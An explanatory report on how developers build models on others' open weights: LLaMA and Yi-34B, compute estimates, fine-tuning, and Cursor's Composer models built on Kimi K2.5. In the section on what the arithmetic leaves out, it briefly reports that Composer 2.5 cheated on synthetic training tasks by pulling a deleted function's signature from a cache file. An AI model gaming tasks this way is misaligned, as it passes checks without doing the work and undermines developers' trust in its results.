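# Follower Models Built on Leading Developers' Open Weights

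## Open weights and the ways a follower can use them

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it, and a good enough predictor can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Training one from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of computing, but some developers publish the finished model for anyone to download. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did so with its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have since become the main suppliers. The developer who publishes a model is the leader for that release, and developers who build on it are followers. A firm can be a leader for one release and a follower for another. Governments that worry about foreign rivals or misuse want to know how much followers gain from these releases, because that is also what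 followers would lose if the releases stopped.

### Weights and architecture

A model's architecture is the design of its neural network: how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the network uses in its calculations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open models, describes them as the numerical values that set a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Training starts from random numbers. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, after each batch, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's predictions of the next token.

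Meta's first LLaMA shows how little of a model the design is. The smallest version has 32 layers, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Together with the standard recipe for such networks, the transformer, those figures fix how many weights there must be. Each layer holds four square matrices for the step that relates tokens to one another and three larger ones for the step that processes each token by itself, and two further tables translate between tokens and lists of numbers:

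$$32 \times (4 \times 4096^2 + 3 \times 4096 \times 10{,}923) + 2 \times 32{,}000 \times 4096 \approx 6.7 \text{ billion}$$

That matches the 6.7 billion parameters that *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports. A competent programmer can set up this untrained network in an afternoon, but training it is expensive. *LLaMA* reports that training the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours.

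### What a release contains and leaves out

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The developer usually keeps the training data, training code and computing infrastructure. For this reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source". Llama, for example, comes with the code for running the model but not the code for training it, and its licence restricts what users may do. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, is one of the exceptions that also include the training data and code.

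Meta disclosed less about its training data over time. The first LLaMA paper has a table of data sources, with 67% of the text from the web archive CommonCrawl, 15% from a cleaned web collection called C4, and smaller shares from others, including 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes its 2 trillion tokens only as a new mix of publicly available sources that excludes data from Meta's own products. EleutherAI, a research group that has published its own open models, considers this the omission that matters, because architectures hardly vary and data accounts for most of the difference between models. According to EleutherAI, a team that wanted to make its own Llama 2 would still have to assemble a dataset, write the training software and hire engineers who can run a large cluster, so the released weights alone would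 not give it a competing model.

The Llama 2 paper, however, notes that pretraining the whole family took 3.3 million processor-hours, and that other companies would not need to repeat this computation because Meta was releasing the models. How much a follower gains from the weights depends on how it uses them. They give little help in training a rival model, but a follower content to start from Llama 2 itself does not need the dataset or the training code.

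### Three ways to build on a release

A follower can copy the architecture and the software conventions, then train from random starting weights on its own data. The conventions are mostly the names that a weights file gives to the network's components. EleutherAI gives the example of one developer who calls the first layer "layer_one" and another who calls it "layer_1". A third party's program written for one will fail on the other until somebody edits it. Programmers design tools for running, shrinking and fine-tuning models around the most popular family, so a follower who keeps that family's names can use the tools without editing them. The Chinese start-up 01.AI adopted Llama 2's architecture for its Yi-34B and pretrained it on its own English and Chinese dataset, though newspapers disputed how much the model owed to Meta.

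Followers gain less from the technical ideas, since most of them were already public. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues credit each of LLaMA's departures from the original transformer to an earlier model (GPT-3, Google's PaLM, GPT-Neo). Followers can also reuse these ideas without the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that Meta had published LLaMA's code before the weights got out, and that anyone with enough chips and data could have used it to train a version.

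A follower that starts from the leader's weights keeps what the leader's pretraining put into them. The result is a derivative model, and its lineage is the chain of models from which its weights descend. The lightest form is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small and targeted set of examples. Fine-tuning may produce only an adapter, a small file of adjustments applied on top of the original weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) observes that adapters are very convenient to share. In continued pretraining, the follower trains the base model further on a large body of new text, for example in another language. In merging, the follower combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Merging involves hardly any training, but it normally works only if the models share an architecture and a common ancestor.

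Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, did much more than fine-tune an existing model to build Composer 2. Wu (2026) reports in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a survey for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that Composer 2's technical report gives its starting point as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

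In the remaining kind of reuse, the follower runs the leader's model on its own machines and trains a different model on the output. Wu reports that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models this way for the first round of post-training on its own model, Inkling. Inkling's architecture also largely follows that of DeepSeek V3. Inkling therefore draws on at least two Chinese releases, but it is not a derivative of either because its weights do not come from theirs. A count of derivative models would miss both Inkling and Yi-34B.

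Generating training data does not require open weights either. A follower can put its questions to a closed model through the developer's paid interface, or API. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build Kimi K3 with the help of Anthropic's closed model Fable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). Beijing has called such charges groundless. A company that sells access can watch for suspicious traffic and close accounts. A follower that has the weights can work unobserved, and can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. Ending open releases would therefore make this practice riskier and cruder but would not stop it.

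### From LLaMA to Chinese weights

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It granted access case by case to academics, government and civil-society bodies, and industry laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but Fortune (2023) reported that it would continue its open research practices. In July it released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version, which it held back because it had not had time to test how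 the model could be abused. Meta released further Llama models until April 2025.

By then Chinese laboratories were overtaking it. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with a model that performed as well as American ones at a much lower cost, and others followed with open releases of their own. By July 2026 Chinese laboratories supplied practically all the world's up-to-date open language models, according to Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that put the largest and best open Chinese model of each month of 2026 at between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while in five of seven months no American open model reached 130 billion. The research firm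 Epoch AI places the best open-weight models months behind the frontier, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

A developer may have reasons besides generosity for giving away a costly model. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) argues that publishing weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. American companies that have used such weights include Cursor and the legal-software company Harvey, which built its model Tenet on Kimi K3. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) compares such cases with American complaints about copying and concludes that the borrowing goes both ways. Global Times and Xinhua, both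 Chinese state media, clearly favor this story, but the details come from the American companies' own technical reports.

### Four forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal here means any step that ends or limits access to a leader's weights. The mildest step is to stop releasing new weights, so that the old files stay available but the next model is offered only as a service. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. A company that had built on an earlier Qwen model could keep using it and lost only the prospect of an upgrade.

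A leader can go further and delete the weights from the sites that host them, or make others delete them, as Meta tried to do with the leaked LLaMA.

A stricter licence changes what a follower may lawfully do with the weights but leaves the files available. Going back from Llama 2's commercial terms to the first LLaMA's research-only terms would be a withdrawal of this kind. It would constrain few followers other than companies with customers and lawyers. Even those companies might not be constrained in using models already released, because some common licences, including Apache 2.0, grant rights irrevocably.

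The last form is a legal bar, in which a government bans releases or requires permits for them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes draft Chinese export rules from October 2026 that would restrict weights above set thresholds but not technology already in the public domain. A bar can also apply to the follower. According to the Hindustan Times article, some in the Trump administration want to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models.

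None of these steps affects a copy on somebody else's disk. The weights are a list of numbers that can be run without contacting the developer, so there is no account to close or key to let expire. Every copy is as good as the original. At the usual two bytes per number, the largest LLaMA takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the developer cannot know who has a copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the release of weights irreversible for this reason. Webster expects that withdrawing a model after its release would have no practical effect because copies would remain online, though firms might take down the official files to show compliance. That is right about determined users but probably a little too strong about everyone else. A law firm is unlikely to build a product on weights that it must download from an anonymous link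 or that its government has told it to avoid.

Withdrawal, then, can mainly deprive a follower of the next model. How much that matters depends on what happens to the lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. In an invented example, a follower runs six months behind, and losing one expected release sets it back another four. If it spends those four months assembling the data and training system it had never needed before, the delay is one-off, and the lag rises to ten months and stays there. If it cannot afford to pretrain a model at all, the slowdown is lasting, because it keeps refining an aging base while the leader moves ahead, and the lag grows to ten months, then fourteen, then eighteen.

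The choice between the two depends partly on money and skill, and partly on whether other developers are still publishing their weights. Meta released its last Llama model in April 2025, but Cursor could still start from Moonshot's weights for Composer 2, which it released eleven months later.

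## How much training a released base model saves

Composer 2 started from weights that Moonshot had produced in a long pretraining run. A rough formula estimates how much computing such a run takes, and so how much a follower can skip.

### Counting the operations

The formula multiplies the number of parameters, $N$, by the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of elementary arithmetic operations, and the 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. In the forward pass, in which the network predicts the next token, each weight takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as many, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, for a total of about six.

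Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in a summary of the Epoch work, give a second method, which is multiplying the training time by the number of processors, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reach. They suggest a fraction of 30% for language models. The two methods roughly agree for the largest version of the first LLaMA. It has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the first method gives about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Meta reported about a million processor-hours, so each A100 averaged about 150 trillion operations a second, a little under half of its peak.

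In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so $N$ should count only those. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for a given token, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Training it therefore takes about as much compute per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

Take an invented follower that starts from a 13-billion-parameter model, and suppose that the leader pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens. The leader's run took

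$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

If the follower continues the pretraining on 100 billion tokens of text in its own language, the same formula gives $7.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 5% of the leader's bill. If it only fine-tunes the model on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, the model sees 150 million tokens:

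$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

The fine-tuning takes some 13,000 times less compute than the pretraining. At the speed Meta got from its A100s, a single processor would need about 33 years for the pretraining, 20 months for the continued pretraining and less than a day for the fine-tuning. The example is only illustrative, but ChatBIT, a chatbot that Chinese military researchers fine-tuned from Llama, belongs at the low end of this range.

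### How a follower adapts a base model

A follower can adapt a base model in up to four steps: extending the vocabulary, continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Few followers take all four. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes an early project that used the first three to adapt Meta's first LLaMA to Chinese.

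LLaMA's vocabulary covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. Its tokenizer split each of the rest into three or four raw bytes, which made Chinese text long and slow to process. The same bytes also appear in other languages' characters, so the model had trouble learning what they meant. Cui and colleagues trained a Chinese tokenizer with 20,000 entries and merged it with the original, for a total of 49,953 without duplicates. They then added rows for the new tokens to the end of the two tables that translate between tokens and lists of numbers, so the old rows kept their values. A 28-character sentence that had taken 35 tokens now took 16. Because the model can process only a fixed number of tokens at once, it could take in about twice as much Chinese text, and it wrote Chinese about twice as fast.

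*Ziya2* (2023), on a Chinese model built from Llama 2, reports that a smaller vocabulary extension of 7,400 Chinese tokens made encoding about 34% more efficient. But the Chinese LLaMA team kept the original vocabulary when it adapted Mixtral, a later open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Its paper, *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024), concludes that extra tokens make encoding more efficient but do not necessarily improve task scores.

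Next comes continued pretraining. Cui and colleagues used 20 gigabytes of Chinese text for their basic models and 120 gigabytes for the "Plus" versions. At the token rate of their sample sentence, 120 gigabytes is something like 23 billion tokens, or less than 2% of what LLaMA had already seen. They kept the hardware needs down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the leader's weight matrices $W$ and trains a small correction beside it:

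$$h = Wx + BAx$$

For one of the square matrices in LLaMA's smallest version, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 at the setting the team used. With the basic 7-billion-parameter model, they first trained only the table of input tokens, so that the model could learn the new Chinese rows without disturbing the rest of its weights. Then they trained both vocabulary tables together with the corrections. This second stage adjusted about 6% of the model's numbers, nearly all of them in the tables; the corrections to the original layers work out to about 0.1%. LoRA mainly saves memory. Every token still passes through all the frozen weights, so the number of operations falls much less than the number of trained weights.

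A model can lose old abilities while it learns new material. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) lists remedies such as mixing old training data back in, or raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) again and then gradually lowering it. It adds that developers still choose the learning rate and other settings for continued pretraining largely by rules of thumb.

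In supervised fine-tuning, the follower trains the model on pairs of instructions and good answers so that it learns to predict the answers. Cui and colleagues used between 2 and 4.3 million pairs, some of them collected through ChatGPT's API, so their Chinese Alpaca models drew on an OpenAI model as well as on Meta's. A narrow task can need far less data. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), Hao, Wang and colleagues used LoRA on four public models to extract facts about historical figures from Hunan province, such as their offices and family ties. The models were two of Alibaba's Qwen models, a Llama model, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. All four improved markedly, and the best, Qwen3-8B, needed only 100 examples. It could already read Chinese, so the examples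 mostly had to teach it which facts to extract and how to format them.

Reinforcement learning is the most expensive of the steps after continued pretraining. To train Composer 2, Cursor put the model in a copy of a real codebase, gave it a task and let it make several attempts. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. In supervised fine-tuning the answers already exist, but here the model must write every attempt itself, and a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The formula $6ND$ leaves out the compute used to write these attempts and the ordinary computers that run the code.

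### Starting from weights or from scratch

Cui and colleagues reported that their models were competitive with models several times their size on C-Eval, a Chinese test of knowledge and reasoning. This comparison doesn't show how much LLaMA's weights contributed, because the larger models also differed in data and design. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on the same text twice, starting once from the released weights and once from random weights.

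In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) used TinyLlama, a model of about 1.1 billion parameters that others had pretrained on 1 trillion tokens of English. They continued its pretraining on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, and trained an identical network from random weights on the same text. They compared the two models on Poeta, a collection of Portuguese tasks scored so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result.

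| Starting point | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | None | 17.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1 trillion more English tokens | 20.9 |
| TinyLlama | 120 billion Portuguese tokens | 27.1 |
| Random weights | 120 billion Portuguese tokens | 11.7 |
| Random weights | 240 billion Portuguese tokens (the same text twice) | 14.9 |

The follower that started from the English base model scored more than twice as high as one without it, for the same training effort. Even the unadapted English model did better on Portuguese tasks than either model trained only on Portuguese. Adding 120 billion Portuguese tokens raised the score by 9.7 points, far more than the 3.5 points gained from an additional trillion English tokens.

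All of these scores are low, as expected for such small models. The learning-rate schedule for the team's from-scratch run came from Google's much larger PaLM and may not have been the best choice. But Tucano, a Portuguese model that another group trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, also scored 14.9.

The advantage can run out, however. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual training, compared models of 2 billion parameters in eight languages. Some started from random weights and others from a general multilingual model, and each then trained on a single language. The models that started from the base had lower loss (error in predicting unseen text) at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The study does not explain why this point differed between languages.

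Larger models need more training tokens to reach the crossover. *ATLAS* estimates that the computing required grows with model size $N$ as $N^{1.65}$. Since computing is proportional to $N$ times the number of tokens $D$, the tokens required grow as $N^{0.65}$. For a model of 13 billion parameters, the crossover would be between 500 billion and 1 trillion tokens, though the study tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters. The invented follower, with 100 billion tokens, would be well short of that and should start from the leader's weights.

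The Portuguese model trained from scratch was still far behind after 240 billion tokens, although it was smaller than the *ATLAS* models and so should have caught up sooner. Different starting points may explain this. The *ATLAS* base was trained on many languages, with 5% of its training in English and 1.4% in each of the other languages tested, and *ATLAS* warns that another base would shift the crossover. The measures also differ, and a model that predicts Portuguese text well can still do badly on tasks.

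A long pretraining run does not always make a better starting point. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) studied continued pretraining on code and mathematics. Loss normally falls along a power law when developers train from scratch, toward a floor that even a perfect model could not get below, but the gains from further tokens level off when they start from a heavily pretrained model. Earlier studies of fine-tuning missed this, perhaps because they used fewer tokens. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* proposes Equivalent Compute, a measure of how much earlier training effectively contributes to the continued run. The compute a leader used to train its base model is therefore only a rough guide to how much that model helps a given follower. A company building a Portuguese or coding model may get much less than the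 full benefit of a trillion tokens of general English.

### Composer and the growing cost of post-training

Cursor announced Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming its base model (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). Users worked out that it was built on Kimi K2.5, and Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed this the next day. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, he wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

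Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which Cursor created for training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's claim that 85% of the computing went into Cursor's own training, leaving 15% for the base model.

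If $B$ is the computing used to train the base model and $F$ is the computing the follower adds, the base's share of the total is $B/(B+F)$. A follower that had to do both would use $1 + B/F$ times as much computing as it does now. For Curió, the Portuguese model that Almeida and colleagues made from TinyLlama, $B/F$ can be calculated from the numbers of training tokens, because the network stayed the same size.

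| Follower | Base's share of total computing | Cost of doing both, as a multiple of the follower's own |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fine-tuning | over 99.9% | about 13,000 |
| Invented continued pretraining | 95% | 21 |
| Curió | 89% | 9.3 |
| Composer 2 | about 25% | about 1.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | about 15% | about 1.2 |

Robinson's figure is uncertain, because he gave it while answering criticism that Cursor had hidden its use of a Chinese company's model, and he did not say whether he was counting operations, processor-hours or money. Even if he was off by a factor of two, Composer would still look very different from the followers higher up the table. If both of Cursor's figures are right, its own computing rose from three times the base model's to almost six times between the two versions.

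A released base model saves the same amount of training however much post-training follows. Both Composers skipped the same pretraining run, but that run would have been a smaller share of total training for the one with more post-training. Cursor could not have started reinforcement learning without a pretrained model, because a network with random weights produces gibberish, so it would never solve a coding task and earn a reward to learn from.

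A better base also seems to improve the results of reinforcement learning. Cursor tested this by giving versions of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards. Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally, which would mean the base limits what the model can learn to do. Cursor disputes this for Composer 2, whose average score and best score over several attempts at the same task both rose during training. This suggests that the model was learning to solve problems it could not solve before. The evidence is one company's account of one run, but it fits the jump in scores on Cursor's own benchmark.

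On that benchmark, CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, close to the 63.9 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and Composer 2's training imitated the same working environment, so it should do well there. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's testing setup, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup, which would make the gain negligible. The extra training made a strong general model much better at Cursor's kind of work but improved its general coding less.

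### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts all tokens equally, but much of the work of pretraining is choosing them. Almeida and colleagues did this work for a model of 1.1 billion parameters that already had a base. They started from Common Crawl, where only about 2% of the pages are in Portuguese. A simple method of extracting the text gave about 100 billion tokens per snapshot of the web, and a more careful one gave only 45 billion. Removing duplicates then eliminated 40% of the remaining pages. They also trained three classifiers to identify educational, scientific and toxic pages, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The resulting collection did about as well as a commercial-grade Portuguese one of similar size and much better than mC4, an older public one.

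A team that pretrains its own base has to do this work for all of its text. Released weights hardly help, because the team cannot tell from them which text the leader discarded. According to EleutherAI, 01.AI had to build both its data processing and its pretraining infrastructure from scratch for Yi-34B.

The training system is also hard to build. Cursor wrote its own low-level code for Nvidia's newest chips and ran Composer 2's reinforcement learning across data centres in several regions, on a platform that can keep hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments open in each cluster. Small choices could ruin a run, as when the engineers let the chips use a faster, approximate form of division in one step and training broke down after about a hundred updates. Composer 2.5 learned to cheat on some of the synthetic tasks, for instance by recovering a deleted function's signature (its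 name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and the company needed monitoring tools to catch it.

A leader's pretraining run depends on many such discoveries, most of them unpublished, and on trial runs and failures that the formula also leaves out. A follower gets the results in the weights but does not learn how to reproduce them. Fine-tuning on 100 examples teaches almost none of this skill. Continued pretraining teaches more of it, because the follower has to run a large cluster, choose good data and keep the training stable, as it would when pretraining from scratch.

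Cursor has since moved on to full pretraining. Robinson said in March that it would do so, and in May the company announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reported in June that the run was under way and used ten to twenty times the computing of earlier Cursor models. Few followers have the resources to do the same. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor had raised $2.3 billion the year before, reportedly had annualised revenue of more than $2 billion, and was about to be bought by SpaceX for $60 billion.

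## Early Chinese language models and Llama

Cursor began by adapting another company's weights and is now pretraining its own model, while the Beijing start-up 01.AI pretrained its first models in 2023 and now fine-tunes models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Before 01.AI made that switch, its Yi-34B became the best-known example in an argument over whether Chinese AI depended on Meta's Llama.

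### Two renamed tensors

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, founded 01.AI in June 2023. Within months a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit valued it at $1 billion, according to TechNode. In early November the company released the weights of Yi-34B, which has 34 billion parameters, and of a smaller version with 6 billion.

Within days, a developer posting as ehartford wrote on the model's Hugging Face page that Yi used exactly Llama's architecture, except that two tensors (named arrays of numbers in a weights file) had new names. 01.AI had called them "ln1" and "ln2", while Llama software uses "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm". These tensors hold the factors that each layer uses to rescale its numbers, so that the numbers don't grow or shrink too much as they pass through the network. The post thanked the team for an excellent model, asked for the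 usual names so that Llama tools would work with it, and predicted that somebody would otherwise publish a copy with the tensors renamed.

Richard Lin, 01.AI's open source director, replied on 14 November that the post was right. He wrote that the team had renamed parts of the code for its training experiments and forgotten to change them back before the release. He apologised and promised to restore the Llama names. The company also told the South China Morning Post (*Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*) that it had not meant to hide the model's source. TechNode reported that the company instead stressed to Chinese outlets that the design was based on the proven structure of OpenAI's GPT.

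Nobody outside 01.AI can check its account of the experiments, but changing two names would have done little to hide the use of Llama's architecture. Other programmers on the page compared 01.AI's code with Llama's and found no other differences. The complaint about credit was fairer. An entrepreneur in Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post that developers should acknowledge a borrowed architecture much as researchers cite a paper.

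The discussion then turned to whether Llama 2's licence would apply to Yi if it adopted Llama's format. The licence forbids using Meta's materials to improve other language models, and it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. One participant argued that these materials include the code as well as the weights, so a version of Yi in Llama's format would be a derivative work bound by the same terms. ehartford answered that the licence covers the trained weights but not an openly published architecture. Hugging Face replied more narrowly that Llama's licence does not apply to the code in its own library, which most people use to run such models. If these replies are right, renaming two layers would not bring Yi under Meta's terms, and Meta could tighten Llama's licence without affecting a model like Yi.

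On 21 February 2024 the New York Times ran an article arguing that China's push to lead in AI relied on American technology, with Yi-34B as its example. "Some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama," the article reported, adding that the start-up had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data. A reader would take that to mean that 01.AI had continued pretraining from Llama's weights. EleutherAI responded that the reporters had misread the Hugging Face discussion, which was about names.

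### Where the parts of Llama's design came from

EleutherAI's rebuttal takes Llama 2's architecture apart and asks who invented each piece. Four pieces distinguish it from the original transformer of 2017.

One of them is SwiGLU, which belongs to the step in which a layer processes each token by itself. The simplest version of that step multiplies the token's list of numbers $x$ by one matrix, applies a curved function, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU adds a third matrix whose output works as a gate:

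$$\text{output} = W_2\left(\text{Swish}(W_1 x) \odot W_3 x\right)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones toward zero. The extra matrix, which brings LLaMA's total for this step to three, improves quality slightly. Noam Shazeer of Google Brain introduced SwiGLU in 2020, and Google later used it in PaLM.

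Rotary position embeddings let the network keep track of word order. Before a layer compares two tokens, it treats their numbers as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's place in the text. For a token at position $m$ with numbers $q$ and another at position $n$ with numbers $k$, the comparison comes out as

$$R(m\theta)q \cdot R(n\theta)k = R\big((m-n)\theta\big)q \cdot k$$

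where $R$ is the rotation. The result depends only on the distance $m-n$ between the tokens, and not on where in the text they stand. Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, introduced the method in 2021, and EleutherAI itself helped to make it popular in the West. Part of the "American" design that 01.AI adopted was therefore Chinese.

The two renamed tensors belong to the rescaling step, and "pre-norm" refers to where that step occurs. In the 2017 paper's layout, a layer adds its result $f(x)$ to its input $x$ and then rescales the sum. A pre-norm layer rescales the input first, computing $x + f(\text{norm}(x))$. This leaves $x$ an undisturbed path through the whole network and makes training more reliable. Several groups proposed this arrangement, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. According to EleutherAI, the inventors of the transformer had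 also used it but described it inconsistently.

Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to run. Each attention layer has several parallel "heads", which compute a query, a key and a value for every token. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the other token's value is passed on. As it generates text, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Shazeer proposed in 2019 that all heads share one set of keys and values, and Google researchers proposed in 2023 that small groups of heads each share a set. Yi-34B has 56 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so it stores one-seventh as many keys and values as it would without sharing.

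None of these ideas was Meta's, and Meta did not release its data or training code. But EleutherAI goes a little too far in concluding that Yi is no more "built on" Llama 2 than on PaLM, which Google never released. 01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), acknowledges that the model's code is based on LLaMA's implementation, and 01.AI could not have taken code from PaLM. A working combination of public ideas is also more useful than a list of them. Meta had used millions of processor-hours on Llama models, and the results showed every later developer that this combination trains well at large scale.

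### What 01.AI did itself

01.AI reports that it trained both Yi models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. The formula $6ND$ gives about $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations for Yi-34B, somewhat more than Meta used to train the largest version of the first LLaMA.

Most of the report describes how the team prepared its training text. The team started with Common Crawl pages and used rules to remove blocked websites, garbled text, repeated phrases and personal information. It then used trained classifiers to remove incoherent, low-quality and unsafe pages. Chinese pages needed this more, since a larger share of them contained pornography or gambling. Next, the team grouped similar documents, labelled whole groups by quality, and deleted duplicates at several levels. It argues that 3 trillion well-filtered tokens are better than 10 trillion barely filtered ones. The team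 also made its own tokenizer with a vocabulary of 64,000 entries, twice the size of Llama's.

01.AI published this report two weeks after the New York Times article, and EleutherAI suspects that the bad press influenced the report's emphasis on data and on the "standard" nature of the architecture. Because 01.AI had an obvious reason to stress its own work, independent evidence is useful.

The shapes of the matrices offer some. Yi-6B has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers, just like the smallest LLaMA. But it has 4 key-value heads where LLaMA has 32, which makes its key and value matrices an eighth as large, and its vocabulary tables are twice as large:

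$$32 \times (2 \times 4096^2 + 2 \times 4096 \times 512 + 3 \times 4096 \times 10{,}923) + 2 \times 64{,}000 \times 4096 \approx 6.0 \text{ billion}$$

The 6.7 billion weights of the smallest LLaMA would not fit into Yi-6B's network without modification. A developer could average the key and value matrices down to the smaller size and replace the vocabulary, so the mismatched shapes don't prove that 01.AI started from random weights. Comparing the weights, as researchers now do to trace derivative models, would be a stronger test.

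The test scores also fit separate training. 01.AI compared its base model with the largest Llama 2, which is twice its size:

| Test | Yi-34B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, in English) | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| C-Eval (general knowledge, in Chinese) | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Gaokao (Chinese university entrance exam) | 82.8 | 23.3 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 54.3 | 64.9 |
| Code | 32.1 | 38.4 |
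| Mathematics | 40.8 | 35.2 |

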